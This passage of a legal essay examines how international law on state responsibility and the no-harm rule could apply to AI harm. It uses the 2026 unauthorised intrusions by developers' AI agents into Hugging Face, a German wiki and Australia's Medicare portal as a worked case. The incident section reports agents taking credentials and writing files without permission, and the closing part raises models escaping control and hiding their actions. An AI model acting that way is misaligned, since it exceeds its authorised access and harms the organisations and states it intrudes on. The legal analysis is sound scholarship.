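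The 2025 climate opinion also supports the wider reading but doesn't settle it. Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, observes that the Court placed the duty to prevent environmental harm within the principle expressed in Corfu Channel. The Court did not say whether a broader duty covers other kinds of harm. Ridings leads the Commission's current study, so her answer will be influential.

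Kenny's objection would be most damaging before a catastrophe. If an AI system killed thousands of people abroad, the injured state could easily name rights that the disaster had violated. But a state that wanted to stop a training run would have to show that some existing rule required the host state to act.

### Compensation and consent

Britain won the case but collected nothing until 1996. It had asked for £875,000, and in December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947. Albania denied that the Court could set the amount and did not pay. Britain then tried to collect from Albanian gold that German forces had seized in Rome during the war. Italy claimed the same gold, and in 1954 the Court declined to decide the dispute because Albania had not consented to the case. Britain and Albania settled in 1992, and Albania paid $2 million in 1996, when it recovered its gold. The award was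 worth about $2.4 million at the December 1949 exchange rate, so Britain received less than the Court had ordered even before adjusting for inflation.

The case reached judgment only because Albania agreed to take part. The UN Security Council had recommended in 1947 that the two governments go to the Court, and in 1948 they signed a special agreement that set out the questions. A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general, but neither of the leading AI powers currently does. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, during a case Nicaragua had brought over American support for the Contra rebels, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. To bring a case there, a state threatened by an American or Chinese AI project would need the host's consent or a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction over that kind of dispute.

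If a state ignores a judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it. The United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto a resolution. In 1986 the United States vetoed a call for compliance with the judgment that Nicaragua had won against it.

Victims might sue in their own national courts instead. Those courts normally give foreign states immunity, though some countries make an exception for injury or damage on their own territory. *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* argues that the exception works badly for cyberattacks, because claimants must prove what the foreign state knew and the attacks are hard to trace. Claims over AI could fail for the same reasons.

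The International Court of Justice can at least act quickly where it has jurisdiction. It can order interim measures long before a final judgment, and it held in 2001 that these orders are binding. In principle, it could order a state to suspend an AI project while the case continued. But in the case that led to the 2001 ruling, such an order failed. Within a day of Germany's request, the Court ordered the United States to stay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, but Arizona executed him anyway.

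### Acting first

A government that expected no help from a court might consider stopping a dangerous project itself. Britain tried something similar in November 1946, when it sent minesweepers into Albanian waters against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers nearby for protection. It argued that the matter was urgent and that the culprits might remove the mines before anybody could examine them.

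The Court unanimously held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines. It rejected Britain's claimed right to intervene as a "policy of force" that in practice would belong to the most powerful states. It treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance but not a justification. The Court considered its declaration of the violation sufficient satisfaction for Albania, and it still relied on the mines found in the unlawful sweep as evidence.

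For AI, this means that a host state's failure to regulate a developer would not by itself entitle another state to raid a data centre, even to secure evidence that might otherwise disappear. Hacking the developer's computers from abroad would raise a similar objection, although states disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Self-defence would also be difficult to invoke, because it requires an armed attack, or on some views an imminent one, and training a model is not an armed attack.

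A state can plead necessity to excuse an otherwise unlawful act, but only if nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril might count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. On present evidence, catastrophic AI risk is neither certain nor inevitable. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so it would not cover an air strike on a data centre.

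A threatened state has more freedom when it acts within its rights. The Court upheld the British voyage of 22 October as a lawful exercise of the right of passage, although Britain had sent the warships partly to test Albania's attitude. A government may likewise ban a foreign model at home, or refuse to sell the developer chips where no trade agreement prevents it. If the host state has broken an obligation, the injured state may also suspend some of its own obligations towards the host, in proportion to the injury and without using force. These measures would put the most pressure on developers that depend on foreign customers or chips.

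## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: private developers and state responsibility

In 2026, AI agents run by American developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, including some belonging to the Australian government. The known damage was small, but the incidents provide real dates and a known developer for working through a claim under the no-harm rule.

### The incidents

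In July, Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI researchers use to share models and data, reported a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Hugging Face told law enforcement but did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the system was its own and that it had been testing its models' skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (ABC13 Houston, 2026). OpenAI later found that the agent had also entered four accounts at four other services, according to Lowenstein's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. Hugging Face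 has its headquarters in New York, so much of this harm may have occurred within the United States.

On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer, describes this and the other incidents on the blog EJIL: Talk! in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026). According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), the site is DseWiki, a wiki about programming, the agents posted more than 18,000 messages there, and the EU is investigating.

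Anthropic acknowledged that an early version of its Claude model had hacked three companies during training, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident. Meta had made a similar disclosure by August, according to the International Bar Association's *AI accountability*. The no-harm rule would not apply if all the victims of a model were in the same country as its developer.

The Australian case clearly did cross one. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on skin medicines in Victoria when it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal is run by Services Australia, a federal agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company emailed Services Australia's public tip-off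 address on 10 September, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice the message. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident, apparently without knowing that an OpenAI model had already entered an Australian system.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September. In *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he said he believed that the model had accessed no personal information, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. He announced a taskforce, sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police, and said that the incident would inform planned legislation on AI. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson,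 2026) reports that the company's statement also covered three other Australian public bodies. At one of them, the agents seem to have downloaded only material already public.

OpenAI agents had also entered websites of the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026). OpenAI denied that this was a breach.

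### Attribution of a private company's acts

If Australia brought a claim against the United States over the Medicare intrusion, it could not simply attribute what OpenAI's model did to the United States, because a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on prevention, list the main exceptions.

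A state most clearly acts through its organs, such as a ministry, an army or a court, and OpenAI is not a state organ. A company can also act for the state if the law gives it public authority, as when a private firm runs a prison and disciplines the inmates. OpenAI was training a model to research public statistics, which needs no public authority.

A state is also responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case over the Contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the Court declined to attribute their abuses to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Australia would have much less evidence of control. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that the US government can force a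 company to take a model off the market, and QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* concludes from this that Australia needs AI that does not depend on a foreign provider. But the power to regulate companies is not control over each thing they do, and nothing suggests that American officials chose this research task or knew about it.

A government can also adopt private conduct afterward. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, their acts became acts of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The United States has not adopted the Medicare intrusion.

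The answer would be different if a government had been using the model. Van Benthem imagines a state that defends itself with an AI model, and the model interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Attribution would probably be easy, since a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. The harder question would be whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent. A state may also be at fault before anyone deploys a system. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines a state's failure to ensure, during development or purchase, that military AI complies with international law.

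### What the United States failed to do

Since OpenAI's acts are not attributable to the United States, Australia would have to base its complaint on the US government's own failure to act. It could point out that the Trail smelter was also privately owned. Private ownership therefore does not prevent the rule from applying, although the tribunal never had to decide what Canada should have done to regulate the company.

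Australia could cite several omissions by the US government. The government could have required developers to cut off internet access when they tested models with strong hacking skills, or at least to monitor those models closely. According to Gibson, OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. That suggests the precautions were feasible, though it does not prove that a reasonable government would have required them in June.

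The timing weakens Australia's case. Hugging Face did not report its break-in until July, and the news media did not report the German incident until September. Unless US officials had private information, they could say that in June they knew only of a general danger. That defence would be much weaker after a similar intrusion today, because every government that hosts a leading developer now has public notice that agents may enter foreign systems during training and testing.

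A complaint about the late warning might be stronger. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and a law requiring prompt notice to foreign victims would have imposed little burden. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. International law treats California's conduct as that of the United States, so the United States could cite this law in its defence. But the law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a report to California would not necessarily reach Australia.

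The United States might also argue that it had left its own agencies exposed to the same AI agents. That would not excuse it, just as a similar defence did not excuse Britain in the *Alabama* arbitration.

Australia would know whom to accuse, which partly answers the objection that AI harm is hard to trace. But in 2026, identifying the source depended heavily on the developer. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, and OpenAI found the Australian intrusion by reviewing billions of its own training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's account also changed. In an email of 10 September, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later said that the model had retrieved some.

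### Whether the damage was significant

Australia would also have to show significant damage. The model retrieved internal files and credentials from the Medicare portal and wrote files to the server. Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network. The main identifiable burden on Australia was investigating the intrusion and securing the system.

The cost of investigating an intrusion is a poor basis for a claim between states. The Trail Smelter tribunal awarded the United States nothing for its investigations. Australia could argue that stolen credentials create a risk of worse damage, but it would need evidence that somebody could still use them. On the facts now public, the harm is probably not "significant".

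Australia could instead argue that the intrusion violated its rights regardless of what it cost. Van Benthem takes two grounds for a violation of sovereignty from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential handbook by experts on how international law applies to cyber operations. They are infringement of a state's territorial integrity, and interference with or usurpation of its inherently governmental functions. Running public health insurance is arguably such a function, but the intrusion did not stop Medicare from paying anyone. The experts also could not agree on how far an operation violates territorial integrity if it causes neither physical damage nor a loss of function.

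Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the trade-off behind their positions, which is that a binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own cyber operations abroad. Even if the rule binds states, OpenAI is not a state, so Australia would have to combine the rule with the Corfu Channel obligation and argue that the United States knowingly let a private company infringe Australian rights. The *Tallinn Manual* requires "serious adverse consequences" for such a due diligence claim, and Australia could hardly show those.

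OpenAI's lack of intent would matter less, because the United States would be answering for its own failure to take care, and a government can fail to take care whether the harm is accidental or deliberate.

Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and none of the measures he announced was a claim against the United States. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, after the apology, Albanese described the company as constructive and open. A close ally of the United States has good diplomatic reasons to proceed this way, but a government that treats such incidents as a matter between itself and a company does little to extend the customary no-harm rule to AI. Australia was also one of more than 20 countries that signed a joint statement calling for global AI standards, which is a request for new rules.

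### Development in several countries

The United States is the obvious defendant in the Medicare case because OpenAI is an American company with its headquarters there. Many AI projects are spread across more countries. Suppose a company incorporated in the United States employs engineers in Britain, trains its model in a Norwegian data centre and serves a user in Brazil, and the model does serious damage in Kenya. A state's duty to prevent harm covers activities in its territory or under its jurisdiction or control, so several states may owe that duty.

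| Link to the project | What that state could do | How clearly it owes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre (Norway) | Inspect the site, preserve its records or shut it down | Clearly, if it should have known what the site was running |
| Staff (Britain) | Require safety tests and order the staff to stop | Clearly, for work they direct from its territory |
| Incorporation (United States) | Impose conditions on the company and penalise it | Less clearly, if no other part of the work happens there |
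| User (Brazil) | Restrict and punish dangerous uses | Clearly for misuse, but hardly for a fault that arose in training |

According to the Commission's commentary on the 2001 prevention articles, when states have competing claims to jurisdiction over an activity, the one with territorial jurisdiction prevails. Britain and Norway therefore have stronger claims than the United States, but the rule does not settle which of the two prevails, because each has part of the project on its territory. Kenya would not have to choose between them, because each state is responsible for its own omission, and the climate opinion confirms that an injured state may pursue each wrongdoer separately.

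The practical danger is that each government does what it reasonably can with its own part of the project and nobody checks the whole. For example, Norway can inspect a building without learning what the British engineers' tests revealed, while Britain can question the engineers but may not be able to see the logs in Norway.

Shipping law has a similar problem. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) summarises a post by Cedric Pfeiler on crewless ships. A state must exercise effective control over ships that fly its flag, but the data it needs may be stored on servers in another country whose laws restrict transfers abroad. A contract between private companies cannot override those laws, so Pfeiler concludes that the flag state must make arrangements with the state that has jurisdiction over the servers. By the same reasoning, due diligence might require Britain to seek an agreement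 with Norway before letting the engineers begin. Britain could not force Norway to agree, but it could refuse to let the work go ahead without the records.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, anyone with enough computing power can run or modify a copy. The state that allowed publication can't recall those copies. The duty to control a particular use then falls mainly on the state where somebody is running the model, but the state that allowed publication can still be at fault for doing so.

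The *Alabama* arbitration supports this distinction. The warship left Britain unarmed, took on its guns off the Azores and attacked American shipping far from British waters. The arbitrators still held Britain responsible, largely because it had failed to stop the ship from leaving. The comparison has limits, since American officials had warned Britain about that particular ship, the two governments had agreed by treaty on the rules the arbitrators should apply, and a model's weights, unlike a warship, have many harmless uses. A claimant would need to show that the government should have known of the danger before the weights were published and could reasonably have prevented or delayed their publication.

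### Suits against the developer

Victims can avoid the problem of attribution by suing the company. In 2004, two members of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation in Washington State, who lived downstream of the Trail smelter, sued Teck Cominco over slag that the smelter had discharged into the Columbia River for decades. Teck Cominco was the successor to the company that owned the smelter at the time of the arbitration.

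In *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco Metals* (2006), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit allowed the case to continue under the federal statute on cleaning up hazardous waste. Although Teck was a Canadian company and had discharged the slag in Canada, harmful substances were leaching from the slag on American soil. In 2018 the court upheld a judgment requiring Teck to pay the tribes more than $8 million for investigation costs and legal fees. The tribes recovered from the company the kind of cost that the US government had failed to recover from Canada in 1941. But in 2016 the court had rejected a claim over the smelter's fumes, the subject of the original arbitration, holding that emitting pollutants into the air was not "disposal" under the statute.

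Australia would also struggle to fit new facts to an existing statute. Foreign governments can generally sue in American courts, and the main US law against computer intrusion lets victims recover the cost of responding. However, much of that law requires somebody to have accessed the computer intentionally, and OpenAI could reply that nobody at the company meant its model to do so. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, warns that important gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A negligence suit might avoid the issue of intent, but courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in such suits.

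Direct suits are still a better remedy than the no-harm rule for an intrusion of this size. Australia would not need the consent of the US government, and it could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over its records. But a suit against a company does not make a government regulate, and after a catastrophe the company could pay for only a small part of the damage.

### Small incidents and a possible catastrophe

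The public record contains only the intrusions that were detected and disclosed. OpenAI reviewed its earlier runs only after the Hugging Face incident, so without that incident Australia might never have learned of the one that affected it. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many there were, and even a complete count would not give the probability of a catastrophe. A model capable of much more damage might also be better at hiding its actions.

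The harm in Australia was also reversible. Services Australia could still investigate and secure its portal, even though the email came nearly twelve weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI was available to answer questions and had an interest in keeping the government's goodwill. If a model had permanently escaped its developer's control, twelve weeks might have been far too long, and the developer's cooperation might not have been enough to stop the model.
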